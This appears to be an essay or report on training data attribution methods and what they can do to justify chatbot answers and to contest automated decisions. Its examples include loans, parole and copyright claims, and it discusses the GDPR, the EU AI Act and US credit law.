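The prisoner also depends on the board for evidence of the system's reliability. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* holds that the public, as well as users, must assess whether a system is trustworthy when errors could have serious moral or legal consequences. A prisoner can hardly do this if the board doesn't share the system's track record.

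### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the model

Unlike the prisoner, a reader who doubts a chatbot's factual answer can look for a document that states the fact. The documents that most affect the model are often different ones. Chang and colleagues measured how much the two sets differ by searching the full training data for about 5,400 facts, once with TrackStar and once with BM25.

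| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average of 1/rank for the first such passage | 0.687 | 0.338 |
| Average change in the probability of the correct answer | +0.83% | +2.11% |

For the last row, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. The passages TrackStar retrieved had about two and a half times the effect of those BM25 retrieved. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar retrieved.

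This measures only what the finished model can still learn from a passage, so a small effect does not prove that the passage never mattered. Chang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of document overlap more as models get larger and train longer.

Some influential passages support an answer without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Others offer hardly any support. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the Ethiopian first name.

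Such a trace could warn a reader that an answer is a guess. When the model was wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated its answer, and many more matched just part of the question or answer. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top passages stated the correct answer, but the comparison is loose because this figure includes facts that the model got wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong were also true, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

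### Facts and calculations

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compares factual questions with simple mathematics. The researchers ranked five million training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 questions of each type, and the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for each answer.

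The answer turned up in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, it turned up only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Answers missing from the data do not fully explain this. The 20 arithmetic questions included (7 − 4) × 7, and for 13 of them a partial search found documents that contained a step of the calculation but had not ranked in the top 500.

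The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, many contained the formula, in mathematical notation or computer code:

slope = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

A document that gives the slope formula can support an answer it doesn't state. If a chatbot says the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 3, a reader can put the numbers into the formula and get 6/2 = 3. The formula and the arithmetic justify the answer together, and the reader has to supply the arithmetic.

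A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, but most pairs of factual questions had no such connection. This bears on the generality problem. If a model uses the same procedure for every slope question, its record on past ones is good evidence about the next. A correct answer about when one library opened is presumably much weaker evidence that the model will be right about another.

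Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed the documents that mattered most for the mathematical answers. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They also suspect some of the shared influence came from the layout of the worked steps.

### Word-for-word matches

OLMoTrace looks for matching text rather than estimating influence. Liu and colleagues made it fast enough to search 4.6 trillion tokens by indexing the training text in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To look up part of an answer, the program finds where it would belong in this order. The longest match must be right next to that place, so the program doesn't have to read the rest.

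In one test, the model correctly solved a problem from an American mathematics competition. The tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the training data. The match supports the step, but the reader still has to judge whether the problem required it.

Exact matching can also miss a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Renaming a variable does not change what a program does, but it breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share. For snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a method that compares overall patterns did.

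Even where there are matches, they may not be in the part of the output that needs justifying. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgments. About 86% of the copied text was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and 1% in the decision. Decisions presumably have a small share because they are much shorter than the reasoning, but a reader who follows the highlighted phrases will still mostly be checking the reasoning around a judgment.

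### Where a model's stated confidence comes from

A chatbot can also say how sure it is, which would be useful to a reader who has no track record to consult. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* whether this confidence depends on training data about the question or on text that is merely about confidence. They put about 4,800 questions to several open models and then asked for the probability that each answer was correct.

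For each answer, they used keyword search to find ten training passages resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the request for a probability and the reply. They estimated every passage's influence by comparing gradients, and compared each passage in one set with each in the other. Their measure is:

(comparisons in which the question-related passage had more influence)/(comparisons in which it had less)

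A ratio above 1 means text about the question mattered more. It was 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for the older OLMo-7B, but 0.78 for the larger OLMo2-13B. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The differences are smaller than they may appear. Leaving ties aside, a ratio of 0.78 means that the question-related passage had more influence in 44% of comparisons, and a ratio of 1.42 means it did in 59%. The ratios barely changed when the researchers left the stated probability out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the scores measure influence on the whole exchange rather than on the confidence specifically.

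Xia and colleagues may also have searched the wrong initial training text. They used a collection called Dolma 1.7, whereas Liu and colleagues list a different one for the OLMo 2 model they describe. But OLMo2-13B's ratio was also below 1, at 0.80, for the later training data, which Xia and colleagues indexed themselves.

A reliabilist would care more about whether the model's confidence is accurate than about where it comes from. If a model is right nine times out of ten when its stated confidence is 90%, a reader can use that figure even if the model learned to produce it from irrelevant text. Xia and colleagues cite several studies that found language models overconfident. The trace suggests a possible cause, but a reader can learn how far to trust the number only by comparing the model's answers with correct ones.

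### When a citation justifies a belief

A document can justify a reader's belief even if the document was not in the model's training data. The document has to state the claim or give good evidence for it, and the reader needs good reason to trust the document. The reader must also come to believe the claim because of what the document says, which is the basing relation again. The chatbot is then much like the tarot cards in Lehrer's case, since it led the reader to the evidence but is not part of it.

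The citation gives less justification if the reader sees it but doesn't open it. Their belief is then only as well justified as the chatbot is reliable at citing suitable documents. Searching for the exact words of an answer will mostly turn up pages that agree with it, so a reader checking the answer has a better chance of finding a page that disagrees by searching for a question, such as "When was the Space Needle built?"

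All this justifies the reader's belief but doesn't show that the model had a good basis for its answer. If a reader finds a reliable record that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, their belief that he did is justified even if the model guessed from his first name. But the same guessing could produce a wrong answer to the next question, which may be about an Ethiopian with a similar name who died in London.

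## Contesting a decision through its training data

A reader who learns from a trace that a chatbot guessed its answer from a first name no longer has a good reason to rely on that answer, even if it is right. Attribution may generally be more useful for undermining outputs and decisions than for supporting them. To defend a refusal, a lender needs records that are accurate, comparable and, taken together, strong enough to support it, while an applicant contesting the refusal may need to find only one serious fault.

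### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat a justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to believe the opposite. In Pollock's standard example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts this reason, although the object may still be red. If a friend who saw the object in daylight says it is white, that rebuts the belief.

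The lender's evidence against the applicant is that six of ten comparable borrowers defaulted. Proof that she has repaid three larger loans on time would be a rebutting defeater, since it supports the conclusion that she would repay this one. Proof that the ten borrowers are not comparable to her would be an undercutting defeater. Attribution is better at finding undercutting defeaters because it points to the evidence the output depends on. Rebutting defeaters often consist of facts the model never had, such as her loans from other banks.

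### A debunking argument

A debunking argument uses the origin of a belief to undermine its justification. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovers that they hold this belief only because of the pill should stop relying on it, since the pill would have produced it whoever won the battle.

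Suppose again that a clerk wrongly recorded one of the ten borrowers as a defaulter. The applicant could then argue:

1. The refusal depends on a record which says that this borrower defaulted.
2. The borrower repaid, so the record is not a reason to refuse anyone.
3. Once the lender puts the record right, its file no longer supports refusing the applicant.

Therefore, the lender's file does not justify the refusal.

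Attribution can help with premise 1, and recalculating the score can establish premise 3, but establishing premise 2 requires somebody to look up what the borrower actually paid. An attribution score does not show that anything is wrong with a record, so undermining a decision requires a separate judgment about the training data, just as supporting a decision does.

Premise 3 is usually false for a large file unless many records share the fault. Debunking works best against outputs that depend on very few examples, such as the predictions about children in Koh and Liang's hospital experiment.

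### A bad origin and a right decision

Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who learns that a pill made them believe this should look the battle up, not conclude that he won. Similarly, a refusal with a bad origin may have been the right decision. A lender that finds a fault in its reasoning therefore owes the applicant a fresh decision, but not necessarily a loan, which would not help her if she could not repay it.

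However, a person can suspend judgment about Waterloo, whereas the applicant goes without the loan while the lender reconsiders. A prisoner who successfully challenges a refusal of parole stays in prison until the board decides again. The delay harms the person who was right to complain, which is a reason to make reviews quick and, where the stakes are high, to offer temporary relief.

A successful challenge sometimes entitles the applicant to the opposite decision. If the applicant qualifies under the lender's rule once the facts are corrected, the lender has nothing left to reconsider unless it wants to change the rule.

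### Correcting a record and deleting it

In the loan example, deleting the clerk's mistake leaves the applicant with a score of 5/9 and a refusal, but correcting it gives her a score of 5/10 and the loan.

The leave-one-out effect shows what would have happened if this borrower's record had been left out of the training data, but the applicant wants to know what would have happened if the record had been correct. Pollock's distinction explains why the answers differ. Deleting the record only removes some of the support for refusing her, while correcting it also adds a borrower who repaid, which is evidence for approving her.

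For a file of n records with k defaults, the two changes are:

deleting one default lowers the score by (n − k)/(n(n − 1))

correcting one default lowers the score by 1/n

Correcting the record has 2.25 times the effect of deleting it when there are six defaults among ten, and nine times the effect when there are nine. Deletion therefore understates the effect of the clerk's mistake most for the applicants with the worst scores.

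The difference can also mislead an auditor who examines a large file. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 records show defaults, but a data supplier recorded 1,000 of those defaults by mistake. Deleting those 1,000 records leaves 5,000 defaults among 9,000 records, and the applicant is still over the threshold. Correcting them leaves 5,000 defaults among 10,000 records, and she gets her loan. An auditor who only tried deletion would wrongly conclude that the mistakes did not affect the decision.

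Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that, in debugging, removing, changing and adding data affect a model differently and so give different measures of attribution. In their credit-scoring task, about 42% of developers wanted to see the effect of removing records, another 42% of giving records more weight, and 16% of changing a label. The label change they were offered switched a label to the next most likely one, but a complainant needs the lender to change it to the true one.

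### Other faults in a record

Deletion is sometimes the right test. The table below lists four possible complaints about one of the recorded defaulters, with a suitable test for each.

| Complaint | Test | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| He repaid, and the file shows six defaults | Correct the record | 5/10 | Lend |
| He repaid, and the file shows seven defaults | Correct the record | 6/10 | Refuse |
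| He defaulted, but is not comparable | Replace him with the next comparable borrower | 5/10 or 6/10 | Depends on whether the next borrower repaid |
| He defaulted and is comparable, but the lender got his record unlawfully | Delete the record | 5/9 | Refuse |

With seven defaults on file, correcting the clerk's mistake would not change the decision. The lender should still correct it, and can then fairly tell the applicant that the refusal stands. But if one recorded default was wrong, another might be too, and a second correction would reverse the decision. She therefore has good reason to ask the lender to check the other six.

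A true record can still be irrelevant. Suppose the borrower ran a shop and defaulted after a flood destroyed it, while the applicant has a salaried job. His default is poor evidence about her, and pointing this out undercuts the lender's reasoning. But she has to apply the same standard to the borrowers who repaid. If shopkeepers are not comparable to her, and two of the four borrowers who repaid also ran shops, the lender should remove all three shopkeepers. Without replacements, five of the remaining seven borrowers defaulted, which raises her score to about 0.71.

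The last complaint is different because the record is good evidence. Suppose the lender bought it from someone who had stolen it. The objection is that the lender had no right to use the record, much as a court may exclude reliable evidence because the police seized it illegally. The theft neither rebuts nor undercuts the conclusion that the applicant is likely to default. Deleting the record is the right test, since the lender should never have had it. The refusal still stands, and the person with the strongest complaint is probably the borrower whose data was stolen.

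### What a challenge requires

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote examine what people need to challenge a decision. They define contestability as having a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they use "revoked" as shorthand for several remedies, including a review, a correction or a rerun of the procedure. For simplicity, they assume the decision is fully automated. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the model's score.

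Huang and Grote distinguish contestability from recourse and justification. An applicant who seeks recourse cooperates with the lender, but one who contests a decision opposes the lender, which may prefer that she never find the mistake. Justification, in their sense, concerns whether an institution should use a model at all, and the institution and its experts must show that the model is reliable and fair. When someone contests a decision, she is the one who has to find the error in it.

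Huang and Grote also separate two standards for the information she needs. A triggering standard requires enough to start a review, while an overturn standard requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error. Proof that a clerk recorded a false default should meet it, even if no one knows yet whether the mistake was decisive. The corrected score of 0.5 would meet the overturn standard. A high attribution score meets neither, because accurate records have high scores too.

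### What counterfactual explanations reveal

Huang and Grote apply these standards to counterfactual explanations, which describe how an output would change if the input were different. A typical one is that an applicant would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. They examine three kinds of error and find that such explanations often don't provide what a person needs to challenge a decision.

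Their example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, a jobseeker with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. To show discrimination, he could use the information that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would also have to show that his illness lowered his score and had little bearing on the work. If the explanation had been that he would have got an interview if he were white, that alone might have been enough.

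The same decision can have many true counterfactual explanations, and an employer can disclose a harmless one, such as that the applicant needed more experience. To rule out discrimination, the employer would have to check combinations of characteristics as well as each one separately, because being a white man might make a difference even if being white or being a man does not on its own. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to check, including the single characteristics.

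The second kind of error is a pattern that does not hold for a particular person. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would have been different if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. Even if the model is 95% accurate, he can argue that he is probably among the 5% it gets wrong, though he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to do so.

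In the third case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure on file is wrong. A counterfactual explanation reveals the error only if it happens to include that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that it would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show Aisha its record and ask whether it is correct.

### The same errors traced to training data

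Huang and Grote do not extend this analysis to training data attribution, but their three cases are a useful test of it.

Attribution would probably add little to Behm's own case. It might identify the past hiring decisions that taught a model to penalise low test scores, which could help a regulator find out who was responsible. But Behm only has to show that the model treated him unfairly, not how it learned to.

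Yaojun could gain more. The counterfactual explanation shows him that his diet affected the prediction, but he has to guess what the model learned about vegans. A list of influential patients might show that the vegans with fatigue all lacked iron and that none had thalassaemia. He could then distinguish his case from theirs, much as a lawyer distinguishes a precedent. This assumes that the list is accurate and that the influential patients resemble him in ways he can recognise, neither of which is certain if the model is a large neural network.

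Aisha would gain nothing from attribution, because the mistake is in her own file and every training record may be correct. In the loan example, the clerk's mistake is in a training record. Attribution could lead someone to that record, whereas no explanation that varies the applicant's income or debts would reveal the mistake. Aisha knows what she owes, but the applicant doesn't know whether a stranger repaid his loan, so she could not recognise the mistake herself. The attribution scores don't indicate which record is wrong either, because all six recorded defaulters have the same influence on her score. They narrow the search from the lender's entire file to six records, which the lender or an auditor would have to check.

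The lender could also choose what to disclose. Huang and Grote call the practice of selecting explanations that suit the decision-maker "explanation hacking", a term they take from Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Attribution allows something similar, because different methods can give different lists of training examples, and the lender could show her the one that looks most respectable.

Huang and Grote's remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. If this were applied to training data, an applicant could ask the lender to recalculate the score without loan records from a certain supplier, or with a disputed record corrected. The case worker might suggest what to ask, since few applicants would know that a supplier had a history of mistakes.

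They limit the number of questions partly because the answers could expose sensitive information, and this risk is especially clear for training data. If the applicant asks what her score would be without a named borrower among the ten, a single answer reveals his credit history: the score falls to 0.556 if he defaulted and rises to 0.667 if he repaid. Such questions would often be better asked by an auditor who can see the records but must keep them confidential.

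### Reasons for the individual decision

According to Huang and Grote, the philosopher Dishaw (2025) holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision, so justifying the model as a whole is not enough. If Dishaw is right, the lender owes the applicant reasons even before she has found anything wrong, and showing that its model is usually accurate does not meet that duty.

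The case of the prisoner whose file lists someone else's conviction gives Dishaw's view some support, since a general defence of the parole board's risk tool would not address her complaint. But an applicant cannot be expected to assess a model's reliability, so there is also a good case for making experts and institutions defend its general use. These duties seem compatible, and a lender could have both.

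A list of influential records would not meet the duty that Dishaw describes, because it gives causes of the particular decision rather than reasons for it. A published accuracy figure would not meet the duty either, because it is a reason to trust the model but is not about the applicant.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people also need to know a system's purposes and values to contest its decisions. One of their examples is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Kolářová and Schmude designed one sheet that presents arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker, and another that lists the principles behind the system. If the agency says it wants to direct help to people who need it most, a jobseeker can object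 that her rating denies her help for no good reason.

Such information gives an applicant a standard for judging training records. For example, if a lender promises to judge people by their present circumstances, she can object to a model that learned mainly from loans made twenty years ago. Without that promise, she would know the records were old but might struggle to say why the lender should not use them.

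Kolářová and Schmude also expect people to accept an unfavourable decision more easily if they agree with the institution's aims. This is an advantage only if the decision is sound, because an attractive statement of aims could discourage someone from looking for a mistake. Kolářová and Schmude partly address this by asking for justifications that invite opposition, and by saying that institutions, not the people they decide about, should be responsible for checking whether decisions are correct.

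### Attribution without the lender's help

An applicant who distrusts the lender's attribution might want her own expert to trace the decision. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* examines how well an outsider can do this kind of tracing without the trained model. It assumes that the outsider has the entire training dataset, which would be the hardest thing for the applicant's expert to obtain because it contains other people's financial histories.

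The outsider trains a substitute model on the same data and traces the substitute's outputs instead. This worked fairly well when the substitute had the same general architecture as the original, even if it was larger or smaller. With a different architecture, the substitute's attribution scores did not match the original's, even when the researchers trained it to imitate the original's outputs. They conclude that attribution is infeasible for an outsider who knows nothing about the architecture. Their examples of models that outsiders can neither inspect nor query include financial risk engines, so the applicant may well have neither kind of access.

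These experimental findings may not hold for a particular decision. If the applicant's score is close to the threshold, a substitute model might approve her, and its influential records would then explain a decision the lender never made. Her expert could use the substitute to look for suspicious records and ask the lender to check them, but would need the lender's own model to show that one of them was decisive.

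### Checking the lender's scores

An outsider can also ask the company for its attribution scores and try to verify them. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, by Ari Karchmer, Martin Pawelczyk and Seth Neel, describes a way to do this without repeating all of the company's work. The method applies to scores that can be added up to estimate what the model would have produced if the company had trained it on a different subset of the data.

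An auditor could retrain the model on a few random parts of the data and measure how far the predictions are from the actual outputs. But this doesn't reveal how good the scores could have been. In one example, a company's scores have an average squared error of 0.22, while the best possible scores would have an error of 0.022. A company that pays data contributors according to their scores might have halved every score to save money. The auditor therefore needs to check a different quantity:

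(error of the company's scores) − (error of the best possible scores) ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest gap that the auditor will tolerate. The difficulty is to estimate the second error without first finding the best scores. Karchmer and colleagues solve this with an exchange of two messages, in which the auditor leaves part of the work to the company and spot-checks the results. The procedure has three guarantees:

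- If both sides follow it, the auditor very probably ends up with scores within ε of the best.
- If the company cheats in any way, the auditor very probably either detects this or still ends up with such scores, however much computing power the company has.
- The number of models that the auditor must retrain grows with 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

In a simpler version without the exchange, the number of retrained models needed grows with 1/ε³. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε² is 100 and 1/ε³ is 1,000, although the actual number of models also depends on constants.

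The guarantees cover the scores as a whole, so they are less useful to someone who disputes a single record. If each example is equally likely to be in or out of the random parts, the gap equals the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores. With an ε of 0.01, one score could be wrong by 0.1 if all the others were exact. In this scheme, leaving out an example changes the prediction by twice its score, so the predicted effect could be wrong by 0.2, far more than the roughly 0.04 effect of one defaulter on the applicant's score. To be sure of detecting an error of 0.04, the auditor would need an ε below 0.0004, and 1/ε² would then exceed six million.

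Even the best possible scores may predict poorly, because adding them up ignores interactions between records. An honest lender can also fail the check if it can only produce rough estimates of the scores. A more basic limitation for the applicant is that the lender and the auditor have to agree on the training data beforehand. If the lender removes an embarrassing record before handing over its file, the check will not reveal the removal. The auditor would need separate evidence that the file is complete, such as a copy the lender deposited when it trained the model.

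None of this is necessary for a small credit model, because the auditor can simply correct the disputed record and retrain.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* shows that a data contributor can inflate its own score, so even honestly calculated scores can be misleading.

### What people do with attributions

Nguyen and colleagues' study suggests that people need to suspect a cause before they can make good use of an attribution. The developers they surveyed chose what to look at based on what they thought had gone wrong. For example, those who suspected that the training data lacked variety often wanted to add more. The developers preferred groups of records to single ones, partly to get an overview of the mistake and test their explanation for it.

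These developers had experience, an interactive tool and the power to change the model, none of which the applicant has. If even they needed an idea of what to look for, a list of ten borrowers alone is unlikely to be enough for her. The interviews support this, since people who used AI systems at work without developing them tended to report a bad suggestion or ignore it. The study did not include people contesting decisions about themselves, who might be much more motivated.

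In music, people may receive a list of similar-sounding works, which doesn't measure influence. Barnett, Flores García and Pardo, in *Exploring Musical Roots*, present a method for finding existing music that sounds similar to a generated piece. They worry that people who use music generators may copy artists without realising it. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) distinguishes such searches from estimates of a training work's influence and from systems that record which music someone fed into the generator to make a particular piece. It describes one search whose similarity rankings largely agreed with human listeners' judgments. That agreement is good evidence that the pieces sound alike, but not that the generator would have produced something different without the older piece in its training data.

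The kind of list a songwriter needs depends on her complaint. If she thinks a generated song copies her chorus, listeners can confirm a close resemblance, which should be enough to trigger a review. If she wants a share of the revenue because the model learned from her work, resemblance is much weaker evidence, as it is for most generated images.

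## Where the law asks for reasons and where it asks for origins

Data protection and credit laws entitle the loan applicant to learn why the lender refused her, so that she can challenge the refusal. The songwriter's complaint falls under copyright law and depends on where the generated song came from, because two people who write the same song independently don't infringe each other's rights.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

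Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, matter most here. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. This right has exceptions, including one for decisions necessary for a contract, but even then a person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

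In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this phrase requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested her credit was very good.

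A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's personal data, the formula, and the value the agency gave her for each factor. It also included scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice held instead that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

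A list of influential training examples would not meet this standard on its own. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The lender's ten records don't show the applicant this. The lender would do better to explain that it finds the ten past borrowers whose income and debts were closest to hers, and refuses the loan if more than half of them defaulted. It could add how much lower her debts would have to be for the comparison to favour her. She could understand all of this without seeing the records.

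The words "actually applied" also exclude some good arguments. The lender could not comply by citing a sound precedent that its model never used, or an argument that a second model composed afterwards. However, an explanation can be accurate even if the procedure it describes is bad. Tajouri and colleagues point out that the GDPR does not explicitly require a decision to be justified. The applicant therefore receives explanatory reasons, and it is up to her to argue that they are not good reasons for refusing her.

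These rules may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) kept this second change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that negotiations could begin once the Parliament had agreed its own position.

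### Mistakes in other people's records

The GDPR also gives people access to their own data, partly so they can find mistakes and have them corrected. This right would have helped Aisha, whose bank had the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. It would help much less with the clerk's mistake in the loan example, because the wrong record is about another borrower.

That borrower has a right to correct the record, but he doesn't know that it affects someone else's loan. The applicant has a strong motive to correct it, but the right to rectification covers only data about herself. She would have to rely on the lender's general duty to keep personal data accurate, which a regulator can enforce. Correcting the record may not be enough. A lookup would use the corrected version immediately, but a neural network would keep the effect of the old one until the lender retrained it.

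The ten borrowers also have a right to privacy. Removing their names might not protect them, since a neighbour could recognise a florist with a certain income who defaulted in a certain year. The Court of Justice held that if the information a company owes someone contains other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

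This ruling covers only information the company already has to provide, and the ten records probably don't qualify. But the procedure would suit attribution, because a regulator could check the six recorded defaults and tell the applicant the result without revealing anyone's finances.

### When a loan officer makes the final decision

Article 22 does not apply if a person makes the decision and uses the model's score only as advice. But the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

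The EU's AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets people ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever used the system must then explain the part it played and the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

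It is not entirely clear when a refused borrower can start using this right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the rules on high-risk systems, which cover credit assessment, apply only from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review also reports. They include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that before that date it has no high-risk system to explain.

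Influential training examples would again be the wrong kind of information. Suppose a loan officer refuses the applicant because her score is 0.6 and she has just changed jobs. Those two facts are the main elements of the decision. The ten records explain only where the 0.6 came from, not how much weight the officer gave it.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the US

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender may not simply tell an applicant that she failed its internal standards or that her score was too low. The official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

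The commentary describes a way to choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with other applicants. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who scores 12 points for income, 15 for debts and 5 for time at her current address, where higher scores are better. Applicants who only just passed averaged 20, 18 and 6. Her income score is furthest below the average, by 8 points, so the lender gives income as the first reason and debts as the second. The lender uses the other applicants' scores to identify the reasons, but those applicants are not reasons for refusing her.

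A list of influential borrowers would therefore be insufficient. Telling the applicant that six of ten similar borrowers defaulted is close to telling her that her score was too low. The lender would have to work out which of her characteristics made her resemble so many defaulters. If the six resembled her mainly in their debts, attribution could suggest that her debts were the reason, but the lender should confirm this by changing the debts in her file and recalculating her score.

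In one respect, American law requires less than the GDPR. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had moved too recently. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute mistakes. As in the EU, these rights cover her own file, not the borrowers' files used to train the model.

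### Copying and coincidence

Copyright infringement requires copying. In 1936, the American judge Learned Hand imagined someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and by some magic wrote the same poem. That person would be an author too, and could own the copyright in the new poem. Someone who creates a work independently therefore hasn't infringed, however similar it is to an earlier one. The origin of a song can settle whether it infringes, while the truth of a claim usually has to be settled on other grounds.

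Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer copying from other evidence. In the US, a claimant can show that the defendant had access to the earlier work and that the two works share features unlikely to arise by coincidence. The defendant can answer that both works drew on a common source, or offer evidence of independent creation. In 1976, a New York court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the Chiffons' "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The earlier song had been a hit, and the two shared an unusual sequence of musical phrases.

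Besides proving copying, the claimant has to show that the defendant took a substantial amount of what copyright protects, which includes a melody or lyrics but not a general style.

For a model trained on much of the public web, access is easy to prove but weak evidence of copying, since the model had access to nearly everything. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in a 2020 case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". It abandoned a rule that let strong evidence of access make up for weaker similarity, partly because so much is now available online. Most of the evidence of copying must therefore come from the similarity itself.

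Attribution could in principle provide the missing evidence. The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably show whether a similarity was due to copying or coincidence. But he sees Dai and Gifford's study of attribution decay as a reason to expect attribution to fail for interesting models, so courts will need other ways to assess copying.

This may be too pessimistic about near-copies, but they resemble the original so closely that a court hardly needs attribution. Attribution decay is more likely to be a problem in the harder cases, where the resemblance is looser.

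Even an exact removal test would not quite answer the legal question, because a model that would have produced the same output without training on a song may still have copied it. Similarly, a songwriter who copied a tune cannot escape liability by proving that he would have thought of it himself a week later.

### Why memorisation has mattered more than influence

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Lemley has represented defendants in some of them. Most of the lawsuits concern the copies developers make to train a model, but a growing number concern its outputs.

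American judges have so far rejected the broadest claims based on influence. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge dismissed the authors' claim that every output of a model trained on their books was an infringing derivative work. Other judges dismissed claims that a model itself infringes simply because its developers trained it on protected works. But a judge allowed the *New York Times* to pursue its claim that particular outputs were substantially similar to its articles. Under these rulings, an influence score would be of little help to a claimant if the output didn't resemble a particular work.

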